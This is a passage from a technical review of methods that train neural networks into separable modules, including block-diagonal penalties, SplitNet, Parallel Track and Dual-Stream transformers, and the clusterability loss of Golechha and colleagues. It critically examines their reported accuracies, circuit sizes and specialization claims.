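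The size of the groups still affects how easily their weights reach zero. With four clusters of 440 neurons, each off-diagonal block has nearly 200,000 weights. If they all had size 0.001, the block's norm would be 0.44, and a threshold of 0.1 would not set the block to zero in one step. A 4×4 tile of the same weights has a norm of 0.004, so it would become zero in one step. Dividing the off-diagonal area into tiles therefore makes zeros easier to reach, but a few useful tiles can stay nonzero and keep the clusters connected. Using one large group per pair of clusters means the whole connection is either kept or removed.

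The penalty also requires an ordering of the neurons, which researchers can fix in advance or learn during training, as SplitNet does. In a network with several layers, consecutive matrices must order the neurons they share in the same way. Suppose the first matrix connects inputs 1 and 2 to hidden neurons 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 to hidden neurons 3 and 4. The second matrix connects hidden neurons 1 and 3 to outputs 1 and 2, and hidden neurons 2 and 4 to outputs 3 and 4. If each matrix is reordered separately, each has two separate blocks and a clusterability score of 1. But every input can still influence every output, because the two matrices group the hidden neurons differently.

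### The k-block-diagonal regularizer

Laplacian eigenvalues can encourage separate blocks without anyone choosing an ordering. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Subspace Clustering by Block Diagonal Representation*, proposed such a penalty for grouping data points that lie near several low-dimensional planes. Their method describes each point as a combination of other points, and stores the strengths of these links in a symmetric matrix $B$ with no negative entries. Ideally, points on different planes have no links. The k-block-diagonal regularizer is the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of the unnormalized Laplacian:

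$$\|B\|_{[k]} = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_k, \qquad L = D - B .$$

Each disconnected piece of the graph contributes one zero eigenvalue, so the sum is zero exactly when the graph has at least $k$ pieces. The sum is not convex, so an algorithm that lowers it may not reach the best solution. Lu and colleagues tested the penalty on 250 artificial points from five subspaces and recovered five blocks, ignoring links smaller than 0.001. A weaker penalty sometimes left the blocks connected, but spectral clustering still grouped the points correctly.

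Researchers have applied the same idea to network weights, mostly in special cases. Since $\lambda_1$ is always zero, the regularizer with $k = 2$ is the Fiedler value, which *Fiedler Regularization* penalizes in deep networks. Filan and colleagues' penalty uses $k = 4$ and the normalized Laplacian. *Task-Feature Collaborative Learning with Application to Personalized Attribute Prediction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the full sum for any $k$, in a linear model that learns many prediction tasks at once. Its graph connects each input feature to each task with an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the model's weight between them, and the penalty discourages unrelated groups of tasks from sharing features. This model has only one weight matrix, so there are no orderings to match between layers.

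In a deep network, the regularizer, like the Fiedler value, would be sensitive to weakly connected neurons. For $k = 4$, detaching three input pixels would be enough to reduce the regularizer to zero.

The gradient would then tend to keep those pixels detached. Once the graph has exactly $k$ pieces, the regularizer acts only on the edges between them, like the penalty of Carmichael, and with the same strength up to a constant. For an edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, that strength is

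$$\frac{1}{|C(i)|} + \frac{1}{|C(j)|} ,$$

where $|C(i)|$ is the number of neurons in the piece that contains $i$. Between two clusters of 440 neurons, this is about 0.0045. For an edge that would reconnect a single detached neuron, it is more than 1.

The regularizer is still used for clustering data. *Graph-based Clustering Revisited* (2025) shows that it simplifies to $k/n - \|V\|^2$, which can be computed without eigenvalues, when the link matrix for $n$ data points has the form $VV^{\top}$ and each row sums to $1/n$. A network's weight graph does not generally have this form.

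### Grouped layers built for hardware

Convolutional networks have long used block-diagonal layers to reduce computation. A grouped convolution divides the channels into $g$ groups, and each group of outputs depends on only one group of inputs, so the layer needs $1/g$ of the usual weights. Learned grouped convolutions choose the inputs for each group during training, often by penalizing or pruning whole sets of connections. Designers often shuffle the channels between grouped layers so that information can spread. They are deliberately creating the mismatched orderings described above, so a network of grouped layers can need little computation without having separate clusters.

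Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Track Transformers*, divide language models in a similar way to reduce communication between processors. Each model consists of eight smaller transformers, called tracks, which run side by side and combine their results after every $D$ layers. With $D = 8$, the processors synchronize a sixteenth as often as in the usual arrangement. The table compares the accuracy of these models and ordinary ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

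| Model size (parameters) | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, D = 2 | MMLU, D = 4 | MMLU, D = 8 | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.360 | 0.317 | 0.271 |
| 13 billion | 0.583 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.571 | 0.374 | 0.384 |
| 30 billion | 0.630 | 0.646 | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 0.488 |

The smallest model scored much lower on MMLU, but the larger ones scored only slightly lower. Differences of one or two points may be noise, since the 30-billion-parameter model did better with $D = 8$ than with $D = 4$. These results suggest that a large transformer can work in eight separate parts for several layers at a time. They do not show that it could work without the exchanges between parts, and Wang and colleagues expect completely independent tracks to perform worse.

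### Block-diagonal layers built for interpretability

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, use block-diagonal matrices to make a language model easier to interpret. A transformer's attention heads copy information between positions in a text, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. Their small model has six layers and six heads, and divides its 516 dimensions into six channels of 86, one per head. They fix the blocks in advance and use no penalty. The model trained on school teaching materials, with these results:

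| Which matrices are block-diagonal | Validation loss | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | |
| Attention values and outputs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| The same, and the feed-forward layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The increase in loss from 2.42 to 2.62 corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 22 per cent. Some of this may be because the model has fewer weights, since a matrix with six equal diagonal blocks keeps a sixth of its original weights. Kerce and Fox conclude that feed-forward layers benefit more than attention from mixing between channels, but feed-forward layers usually contain more weights, so making them block-diagonal also removes more.

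All three versions keep the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers in separate running sums. In another comparison that allowed limited mixing between heads, this design had a loss of 2.67, compared with 2.58 for a single sum. The total increase in loss over an ordinary transformer is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Even the most restricted model is not fully separated, because the matrices that determine which positions each head attends to remain dense and read from all six channels. A change in one channel can therefore alter what another head copies, even though no weight carries content directly between them.

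## SplitNet, which splits a classifier by groups of classes

Kerce and Fox decided in advance which dimensions of their model would belong together. Splitting an image classifier also requires dividing its classes, and a bad division makes different blocks learn the same features. If dogs and cats end up in different blocks, for example, both blocks have to learn to detect fur. *SplitNet* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2017) learns which classes belong together during training, at the same time as it learns the weights and which features serve each group. The finished network is a tree, with a trunk of early layers and separate branches that each score their own classes. The researchers wanted a smaller network that could run on several processors, and did not set out to make it interpretable. They describe the method in more detail in a patent application, *Electronic Apparatus and Method for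 Optimizing Trained Model* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2018).

Parts of SplitNet's idea already existed. *Blockout* (2015) learns cluster memberships and uses them to mask a weight matrix into blocks. Ahmed, Baig and Torresani (2016) trained a network with a shared trunk and branches for separate sets of classes, and learned the sets along with the weights. Their branches all use the trunk's features, whereas SplitNet also divides the features so that no two branches use the same one.

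### Assigning features and classes to groups

The last layer is the simplest case. Its weight matrix $W$ has a row for each of $D$ features and a column for each of $K$ classes. The researchers choose the number of groups, $G$. Let $p_{gi}$ be 1 if feature $i$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_{gj}$ do the same for class $j$. Every feature and every class belongs to exactly one group, so

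$$\sum_g p_{gi} = 1, \qquad \sum_g q_{gj} = 1 .$$

If features connect only to classes in their own group, sorting the rows and columns by group makes $W$ block-diagonal. With $G$ equal groups, $1/G$ of the weights remain.

During training, memberships can be fractional. SplitNet computes $p_{gi}$ and $q_{gj}$ from unrestricted numbers $\alpha_{gi}$ and $\beta_{gj}$, using the same softmax as the soft cluster assignments described earlier, and learns these numbers together with the weights. Hwang and colleagues also describe optimizing the memberships directly, constrained to add up to 1. This often converged faster, but the softmax tended to produce more meaningful groups.

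### The three penalties

The full objective is

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_{l} \|W^{(l)}\|^2 + \sum_{l \ge S} \left( \gamma_1 R_W + \gamma_2 R_D + \gamma_3 R_E \right),$$

where the second term is ordinary weight decay and $S$ is the first layer to be split. The first penalty acts on the weights between groups:

$$R_W = \sum_{g,i} (1 - p_{gi}) \sqrt{\sum_j (W_{ij}\, q_{gj})^2} \; + \; \sum_{g,j} (1 - q_{gj}) \sqrt{\sum_i (p_{gi}\, W_{ij})^2} .$$

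When all memberships are 0 or 1, the first half of the penalty sums the L2 norms of each feature's weights to the classes in each other group. The second half sums the L2 norms of each class's weights from the features in each other group. Both halves are group lasso penalties, so they shrink whole slices of a row or column together.

The other two penalties depend only on the assignments. Write $p_g$ and $q_g$ for the vectors of all memberships in group $g$. Then

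$$R_D = \sum_{g<h} \left( p_g \cdot p_h + q_g \cdot q_h \right), \qquad R_E = \sum_g \left[ \Big(\sum_i p_{gi}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_j q_{gj}\Big)^2 \right].$$

$R_D$ measures overlap between groups. Because a feature's memberships add up to 1, feature $i$ contributes $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \sum_g p_{gi}^2)$, which is zero only if the feature belongs entirely to one group. $R_E$ penalizes unequal group sizes. It equals the balance penalty that GAP later used, apart from a constant, applied once to the features and once to the classes.

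The 2×2 example shows how the three work together. Treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as features and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as classes, with weights of 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it, and use two groups:

| Assignment | $R_W$ | $R_D$ | $R_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ with $y_1$, $x_2$ with $y_2$ | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_1$ with $y_2$, $x_2$ with $y_1$ | 3.60 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All memberships ½ | 1.81 | 1 | 4 |

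Without $R_W$, nothing would connect the groups to the weights. The first two rows would have the same penalty, and removing the cross-group weights at the end could delete the strongest ones in the layer.

Without $R_E$, the best assignment would put everything in one group. No weights would then run between groups, so $R_W$ and $R_D$ would both be zero, but the network would not be split. Hwang and colleagues saw this happen when they set $\gamma_3$ too low.

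Without $R_D$, the assignments in a new network could stay blurred, leaving no clear place to cut. In the table, $R_W$ is lower for the natural division than for half memberships, but the weights there already have a clear structure, which a new network lacks. If all four weights were 0.5, $R_W$ would be 2.0 for either division into pairs and only 1.41 for half memberships. More generally, when all weights have equal size, $R_W$ is $\sqrt{G}$ times as large for equal, separate groups as for equal memberships.

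Exactly equal memberships are a bad starting point even with all three penalties. The overlap penalty is at its maximum there, so its gradient is zero and nothing pushes the groups apart. $R_W$ also simplifies to an ordinary group lasso on entire rows and columns, which can remove features before any groups have formed. SplitNet therefore starts the memberships close to, but not exactly, $1/G$.

Batch normalization creates another problem, because training can lower $R_W$ by shrinking the weights and enlarging the learned scale factors to compensate. Hwang and colleagues suggest dividing $W$ by its norm inside the penalty or switching off the scale factors.

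### From soft assignments to separate branches

Training then takes four steps:

1. Start from random or pretrained weights, with nearly equal memberships.
2. Minimize the full objective by stochastic gradient descent. The memberships move towards 0 or 1, and the weights between groups shrink until almost nothing is left of them.
3. Sort each layer's rows and columns by group, keep the diagonal blocks and discard the rest. Each block becomes a smaller layer of its own.
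4. Fine-tune the smaller layers with only the task loss and weight decay.

The third step makes the separation exact by deleting the small weights that remain between groups. Fine-tuning can then repair any damage without restoring those weights, because they are no longer part of the network. A network that only has a low n-cut could become entangled again if it kept training without the penalty.

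The savings begin only after the network is cut, because during the joint optimization it still has all its weights plus the assignments. Shijia Wang's slides on *SplitNet* (2017) list efficient training on several processors from the start as future work.

### How the split extends to earlier layers

Splitting only the last layer leaves everything before it in one piece. To extend the split, SplitNet uses the fact that the inputs of one layer are the outputs of the layer before. If the last layer assigns a feature to group 2, the neuron that produces it must also be in group 2. In symbols,

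$$q_g^{(l)} = p_g^{(l+1)} .$$

So the assignment of classes to groups determines the group of each output in every layer back to layer $S$, although the network learns all these assignments together during training. The condition also rules out the mismatched orderings described in the previous section.

For a convolutional layer, SplitNet replaces the grid of weights between each pair of channels with its L2 norm and treats the result as an ordinary matrix. Residual networks have shortcuts that add the input of a pair of layers to the pair's output. The input and output must also use the same grouping, or the shortcut would carry signals from one group to another.

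So far this gives parallel branches that all start at the same layer. To build a tree with several levels, the method lets groups divide again:

$$p_g^{(l+1)} = \sum_s p_{gs}^{(l+1)} ,$$

where $s$ runs over the subgroups of $g$. An earlier layer might have a group for animals and one for vehicles, and a later layer might divide the animals further. Hwang and colleagues suggest branching where the number of channels doubles.

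The layers before $S$ stay whole because they detect features that every class needs, such as dots, stripes and colours. If the split extended to the first layer, each branch would have to learn its own stripe detectors. The branches remain connected through the trunk in the weight graph because, although each starts from its own subset of the trunk's last features, all these features come from the same earlier neurons.

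### Accuracy and savings

The researchers tested SplitNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. According to Wang's slides, they trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images after setting some aside for validation. They used a wide residual network, which has extra channels in each layer, on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers.

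On CIFAR-100, splitting only the last layer saved very little, because most of the weights are in the convolutional layers. Splitting the last six layers removed 32 per cent of the parameters and 15 per cent of the computation, and accuracy rose by about 0.3 points. That is only about 30 of the 10,000 test images, so it is safer to treat accuracy as unchanged. Deeper and hierarchical splits saved more but lost some accuracy.

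Results on ImageNet depended on the architecture. AlexNet has most of its parameters in the fully connected layers at the end, so SplitNet removed a large share of them with a minor loss of accuracy. It reduced computation only slightly, because most of the computation happens in the earlier convolutional layers, which remain shared. ResNet-18 lost more accuracy the deeper the split went. Hwang and colleagues suspect that its layers, with at most 512 channels, are too narrow to divide among 1,000 classes.

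They then doubled the number of channels in ResNet-18 and split the last six layers. The split removed 38 per cent of the parameters and 12 per cent of the computation, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points on average. But doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights of a convolutional layer, so the split network was still more than twice the size of an ordinary ResNet-18. The result shows that a widened network can be split without losing accuracy, but it isn't evidence that SplitNet is a good way to shrink a standard one.

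*NestedNet* (Kim, Ahn and Oh, 2017), a rival method published later the same year, provides an outside comparison. It places smaller networks inside a larger one, and they share weights with it. For CIFAR-100, the inner network learns the dataset's 20 broad categories and the full network learns the 100 classes. The table converts the paper's reported accuracies to error rates. In the network names, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width factor.

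| Network | Parameters (millions) | Error rate on 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit, 14-8 | 10.8 | 24.2% |
| SplitNet, 14-8 | 7.4 | 25.1% |
| NestedNet, 14-8 | 10.8 | 22.7% |
| Unsplit, 32-4 | 7.4 | 24.3% |
| NestedNet, 32-4 | 7.4 | 23.4% |

Here SplitNet's error was 0.9 points higher than the unsplit network's, a small gap that could come from differences in training. The unsplit 32-4 network, which is deeper and narrower, is a more useful comparison. It has the same number of parameters as SplitNet and made no more errors, so someone who only wanted a smaller network could have trained it instead. Kim, Ahn and Oh attribute NestedNet's advantage to shared knowledge, which SplitNet's independent groups cannot have, but NestedNet also learned from the labels of the 20 categories.

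The branches can run in parallel, with each processor holding a copy of the trunk and one branch. The processors only need to compare their highest class scores at the end. The measured speed-up was at most 1.44-fold because every processor repeats the trunk's computation.

### Learned groups and human categories

The objective contains no information about what the classes mean, so any grouping of related classes is learned from the data. Hwang and colleagues examined a CIFAR-100 network whose last layer they had split into four groups. The dataset sorts its 100 classes into 20 categories of five. All five classes in the category "people" (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) ended up in the same group, and in every category at least three of the five classes stayed together.

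If 100 classes are assigned at random to four groups of 25, each category has about a 0.39 probability of having three or more of its five classes in one group, so about eight of the 20 categories would pass the test by chance. All 20 passed, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the test is lenient, because a category can pass with two of its five classes in other groups. The result also doesn't show how well deeper branches follow human categories, because SplitNet split only the last layer of this network.

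The researchers also compared learned groups on CIFAR-100 with random groups, the dataset's own categories, and groups found by spectral clustering on the weights of a network they had already trained. Learned groups did best and random groups did worst. On ImageNet, learned groups beat random ones in every experiment.

Human categories did better than random groups, which is good evidence that it matters which classes share a branch. If unrelated classes share one, several branches have to learn the same features, which wastes capacity. Learned groups did better than human categories, but this result is harder to interpret. The other networks were split before training, while SplitNet began with all its connections and lost them gradually. Hwang and colleagues credit part of its accuracy to starting with all the connections. They could have separated this effect from the effect of the groups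 by training a new network from scratch, already split into the groups SplitNet had found, but they report no such test.

### Removing a branch

SplitNet comes closer to producing modules than the penalties on eigenvalues did. Each branch has an identifiable function, scoring its own classes, and no weights connect it to the other branches. SplitNet learns which classes to group together, but the specialization of the branches is partly built in. The method divides the output layer among the groups, so a branch cannot affect the score of another group's class, whatever its neurons have learned.

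If we removed a branch, the network could no longer predict that branch's classes. The scores of all other classes would stay the same, and there would be fewer wrong classes to choose from, so accuracy on images of the remaining classes could not fall. Hwang and colleagues report no experiment on this, and none is needed. Deleting the same classes from the last layer of an ordinary classifier would have the same effect on its answers, but in SplitNet we can also delete the hidden neurons used for those classes.

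The trunk was trained on images of all the classes, so it may still contain most of the information needed to recognize the removed ones. One could test this by training a new branch on the trunk's features and counting how many examples it needs to learn those classes. A branch kept alone may also fail on unfamiliar images. During training, its scores were compared with those of the other branches, and without them it assigns every image to one of its own classes.

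Avranas and Kountouris ran removal experiments on a related design in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022). Their classifiers are made of blocks that each add together the outputs of 10 to 32 parallel branches. Before training, they assign every class to several branches, regardless of the class's meaning. An additional loss then uses the class labels to keep each branch inactive for classes not assigned to it. A later section covers this approach more fully.

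Removing the branches assigned to an image's class from one block lowered accuracy, while removing unassigned branches left it unchanged or improved it slightly. The researchers also tested whether the branches assigned to a single class could recognize that class on their own, without further training. On CIFAR-10, 93 per cent of the images that such a classifier accepted belonged to its class, and it found 77 per cent of the images in that class. The same procedure on an ordinary network gave 13 and 56 per cent. The extracted classifiers had 38 per cent of the original parameters.

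Arbitrary groups did no harm in Coded ResNeXt, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.9 to 78.8 per cent. In SplitNet, random groups did worse than meaningful ones. One likely reason is that SplitNet's branches exchange nothing after the split, so unrelated classes in one branch cannot use features from another. In Coded ResNeXt, every block receives the summed output of all the branches before it.

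Adding the branches' outputs turned out to be essential. When Avranas and Kountouris placed them side by side instead, the extracted classifiers were right about fewer than 20 per cent of the images they accepted. The two researchers explain that a later block can then detect which branches are inactive and so get information about the class. SplitNet removes the connections that would carry this information.

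Later work has used SplitNet's kind of tree more for speed than for understanding networks. *SplitPlace* (2021) distributes neural networks over small devices near their users, and chooses between giving each device some consecutive layers and "semantic splitting", which gives each device a branch with its own features. According to *SplitPlace*, the branches respond faster because they run in parallel, but are generally less accurate because they share so little information.

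## The clusterability loss with fixed clusters in small networks

SplitNet divides the classes among its branches, which partly determines what each branch does. Golechha and colleagues instead divide the neurons into equal blocks before training, without assigning them functions. They use a loss that depends only on the weights and rewards the network for concentrating them inside the blocks. If the blocks then took on different functions, that would be evidence that separation alone can turn clusters into modules.

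The work exists in three versions. Golechha, Cope and Schoots wrote the first, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, for a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. In February 2025, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues changed the score and extended the method to transformers in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. In July they published a revision, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, in which they withdrew one of their main conclusions.

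### The loss and its sign

The clusterability score $C$ is the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies inside clusters. For every weight matrix $u$ that should separate, the loss includes a reward for its score $C_u$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} - \lambda \sum_u C_u .$$

The clusters are contiguous. If a matrix joins two layers of 64 neurons and there are four clusters, the first 16 neurons of both layers form one cluster, the next 16 form another, and so on. When $C$ is high, the matrix is therefore nearly block-diagonal without any reordering.

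The papers are inconsistent about the sign of the clusterability term. The February 2025 version subtracts it in one formula and adds it in another, and the 2024 version adds it. Adding $C$ itself would make gradient descent move weight out of the clusters, so a plus sign is correct only if the added term is something like $1 - C$. The trained networks reached high clusterability scores, so the code presumably had the right sign.

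The strength $\lambda$ also differs between the main text, which gives 40, and the appendix, which gives 20. The appendix of the 2024 paper also lists 20, so that value may be left over from there. Both values are large compared with the task loss, which is about $\ln 10 = 2.3$ for an untrained classifier with ten classes. Raising one matrix's $C$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the total loss by 15 when $\lambda = 20$ and by 30 when $\lambda = 40$. Golechha and colleagues nevertheless found similar results for different values of $\lambda$, and the gradients may explain why.

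### How the gradients act on the weights

Let $T$ be the total squared weight of the matrix and $I$ the part inside clusters, so that $C = I/T$. A weight $w$ inside a cluster contributes $w^2$ to both $I$ and $T$. A weight between clusters contributes only to $T$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = \frac{2wT - 2wI}{T^2} = \frac{2w(1-C)}{T} \quad \text{inside a cluster}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = -\frac{2wI}{T^2} = -\frac{2wC}{T} \quad \text{between clusters}.$$

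Training raises $C$, so it enlarges weights inside clusters and shrinks weights between them, each in proportion to its size. In the 2×2 example from the first section, the derivative of $C$ is 0.013 for a weight of 0.9 inside a cluster and −0.120 for a weight of 0.1 between clusters. Once the weights between clusters have shrunk to 0.01, their derivative is only −0.012. The pressure on these weights therefore fades as they approach zero, while the pressure from the eigenvalue penalty of Filan and colleagues does not.

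As a result, crossing weights need not reach zero. If the task loss pulls on a crossing weight with a gradient of size $g$, the two forces balance when the weight has size

$$|w| = \frac{g\,T}{2\lambda C} .$$

Under the clusterability loss, any task gradient on the crossing weights, however small, keeps them from reaching exactly zero. If that gradient stayed the same, doubling $\lambda$ from 20 to 40 would halve the remaining crossing weights and so reduce $1 - C$ to about a quarter of its value. The group lasso instead sets a block of weights to exactly zero if the task gradient on it is below a threshold.

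We can also work out how $C$ would change if training followed only the clusterability term, in very small steps. The squared weight that the clusters gain then equals the squared weight that the connections between them lose. $T$ stays constant, and

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{4\lambda}{T}\, C\,(1-C) .$$

This is the equation for logistic growth, so $C$ follows an S-shaped curve. The ratio $C/(1-C)$ grows exponentially, from 1/3 when $C$ is 1/4, the chance value for four clusters, to 99 when $C$ is 0.99. The ratio is always finite, so $C$ never reaches 1.

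The relative strength of the two gradients also changes during training. At $C = 0.25$, weights inside clusters grow three times as fast, relative to their size, as crossing weights shrink. Near $C = 1$, the factor $1 - C$ is close to zero, so the loss acts almost entirely on the crossing weights and barely affects how the other weights fit the data. If those other weights are enough for the task, a stronger penalty does little harm to the fit, which would explain why the exact value of $\lambda$ made so little difference.

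The actual training used Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Small crossing weights can therefore shrink faster than the formulas predict, but Adam does not normally leave them at exactly zero either.

### Why arbitrary clusters did as well

In 2024, Golechha, Cope and Schoots trained each network normally for one epoch, used spectral clustering to find clusters in its weights, and then trained it for ten more epochs with the clusterability loss added. They began with normal training so that important connections could form before the clusters divided the network.

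In the later work, Golechha and colleagues also tried finding clusters from how similarly the weights' gradients behaved during training, assuming that weights which change together belong to the same computation. These clusters gave a slightly higher $C$ at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training. Results also did not depend on how long the network trained normally before they added the loss. They therefore use arbitrary blocks and mostly apply the loss from the first step.

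Under the logistic equation, such an advantage is small. A search that raised the starting value from 0.25 to 0.4 would double $C/(1-C)$, but reaching 0.99 from 0.25 requires multiplying that ratio by 297, so the search would save about 12 per cent of the time. In its first few steps, a network also hasn't learned anything that the blocks could split, and its hidden neurons are interchangeable.

### Separation and accuracy on three tasks

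Two of the test networks classify small images, and the third adds numbers:

| Task | Network | $C$ after training | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Perceptron with two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 0.99 | Similar to the original |
| CIFAR-10 | One convolutional layer with 16 channels, then two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 0.99 | Similar to the original |
| Addition modulo 113 | One-layer transformer with 128 dimensions and four attention heads | About 1 | Solves the task completely |

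Four equal blocks chosen without looking at the weights have a $C$ of about 0.25 before training, so these are large increases. The values of 0.99 come from the 2024 paper, whose score uses unsquared weights. The printed formula does not take absolute values, so positive and negative weights can cancel. If the crossing weights in the 2×2 example were 0.1 and −0.1, the score would be 1.8/1.8 = 1, even though both connections existed. The 2025 score prevents this by squaring the weights.

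A squared score of 0.99 would still leave noticeable connections between clusters. Suppose a 64×64 matrix has four equal clusters, and that all weights within clusters have one magnitude and all weights between clusters have another. At $C = 0.99$, the weights between clusters are about 6 per cent as large as those within, but there are three times as many of them, so about 15 per cent of the total absolute weight would still be between clusters.

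It is uncertain how much the clusterability loss reduces accuracy. The 2024 paper reports that the clustered networks perform similarly to the originals but gives no accuracies for comparison. It also mentions a CIFAR-10 network that exceeds 95 per cent on every label. Filan and colleagues reached only about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 test images with much deeper VGG networks, so the higher figure probably refers to training images, which would make it weak evidence of how the loss affects performance on new ones.

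The CIFAR-10 network's clusters are also separate only between the first hidden layer and the second. The paper's picture of a clustered layer shows the 64×64 matrix between these layers. The matrix before it has 4,096 inputs and 262,144 weights, about 98 per cent of the network. If that matrix stays dense, every cluster can use every feature the convolutional layer detects. The output layer can combine all four clusters.

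The transformer is a stricter test, because Golechha and colleagues made all of its components clusterable. The model learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that an ordinary transformer does this by representing the numbers as sines and cosines of a few frequencies and combining them with trigonometric identities.

Golechha and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the clustered model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input numbers, and found a similar pattern of frequencies. They conclude that the clustered model learned the same algorithm. But the embeddings show only how the computation starts. One could test whether the clusters had become modules by removing each in turn and checking whether particular frequencies disappeared from the rest of the computation.

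### Switching clusters on and off

The researchers tested whether clusters in the image classifiers had specialized. They set the activations of either a single cluster or all but one of the four clusters to zero, then measured accuracy on each class. If a single cluster handled trucks, accuracy on trucks should be high with only that cluster on and low with only that cluster off.

In the 2024 paper, accuracy varied between clusters and classes, and Golechha, Cope and Schoots concluded that individual clusters had learned "near-complete circuits" for various labels. A circuit here is a part of a network that is sufficient for a particular behaviour. Golechha and colleagues repeated the claim in February 2025, writing that the clusters of models trained on CIFAR-10 specialize on different labels.

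But accuracy can be uneven across classes without specialization. Zeroing three quarters of a layer shifts the class scores by different amounts, and the damaged network may give the same few answers for most images. A network that always answers "cat" gets every cat right and everything else wrong, so its results by class would look as if a cluster had specialized in cats, even if the network could not tell a cat from a truck. Avranas and Kountouris guarded against this in their tests of Coded ResNeXt by also counting how many of the images that a classifier accepted belonged to its class.

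An ordinary network, put through the same tests, provides another check. Its blocks have no reason to specialize, so any unevenness that they show must have a different cause. The July 2025 version puts such a network beside the clustered one, and finds the clusters no more specialized than the ordinary network's. The conclusion about specialization changed with that comparison:

| Version | Score in the loss | Choice of clusters | Ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 on/off tests | Conclusion for the image classifiers |
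|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Unsquared weights | Spectral clustering after one epoch | No | Specialized clusters and smaller circuits |
| February 2025 | Squared weights | Equal contiguous blocks | No | Specialized clusters and smaller circuits |
| July 2025 | Squared weights | Equal contiguous blocks | Yes | No added specialization, but smaller circuits |

The two earlier titles both state that modularity aids interpretability, while the latest only announces a study of it. Citing the earlier versions as evidence that this loss produces specialized clusters in image classifiers relies on an interpretation that its authors have since dropped.

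The negative result also might not hold for a loss that separated every layer. In this network, an early layer supplies all clusters with the same features and an output layer combines them, so training puts little pressure on the network to divide the classes among its clusters.

### Circuit size

Smaller circuits are the one benefit that appears in all three versions. For each label, the researchers automatically pruned a network, removing weights as long as it still performed well on that label. They define the effective circuit size as the share of weights that remains. A smaller circuit has fewer connections for a person to examine.

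The clustered networks had smaller circuits for all 20 labels across CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the unclustered network's circuits had between 33 and 90 per cent more weights than the clustered network's, depending on the label, with an average of 61.25 per cent. Relative to the unclustered circuits, the clustered ones were about 37 per cent smaller on average. On MNIST, the unclustered network's circuits had between 8 and 68 per cent more weights, with an average of about 38 per cent.

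The circuits for the ten labels in each dataset seem to come from the same pair of networks, so the labels are not ten independent tests. Another training run could shift the results for all ten together.

It is also unclear which method produced these numbers. All 20 percentages are identical in the 2024 and February 2025 papers, even though the printed score and the choice of clusters changed in between. The code may have used squared weights from the beginning, but new networks with different clusters are very unlikely to give exactly the same percentages. The measurements probably come from the 2024 networks, with clusters found by an algorithm. The July 2025 version still reports the average of 61.25 per cent.

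Another problem is the number of weights the loss acts on. The July 2025 version counts 1,024 penalized connections among the network's 271,424. A 64×64 matrix has 4,096 weights, and the 4 × 256 = 1,024 weights in its four 16×16 blocks are the ones inside the clusters, which the loss enlarges. The loss shrinks the other 3,072.

Both numbers are only small fractions of the network, 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, but every circuit on CIFAR-10 contains less than 1 per cent of the network's weights, or fewer than about 2,700. The loss therefore suppresses more weights than any of these circuits contains.

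The circuits may be smaller simply because clustering removes weights that cross between clusters, which make up three quarters of the clustered matrix. If half of an ordinary circuit lay in that matrix, and three quarters of that half crossed between clusters, removing only those weights would shrink the circuit by 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent, about the reduction the researchers found. Nobody has published how the circuits divide among the layers, so this is only a possibility.

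To test whether clustering itself makes circuits smaller, researchers could delete 3,072 randomly chosen weights from the same matrix of an ordinary network, train it to the same accuracy and extract its circuits. If these were as small as the clustered network's circuits, the benefit would come from having fewer weights, not from their arrangement in clusters. Filan and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared networks with shuffled copies of themselves.

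### Counting linear regions

Golechha and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons why clustered networks should be simpler. The first applies to networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of its input. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions with flat boundaries, and the network computes one linear function in each region. A network with fewer regions computes a simpler function.

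A layer of $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Golechha and colleagues argue that if the layer consists of $k$ separate clusters with $n_1, \dots, n_k$ neurons, the clusters' counts add up. Leaving out a factor for the previous layer, they replace

$$2^{n_1 + \dots + n_k} \quad \text{with} \quad 2^{n_1} + \dots + 2^{n_k} .$$

For four clusters of 16 neurons, this would reduce the maximum from about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ to 262,144.

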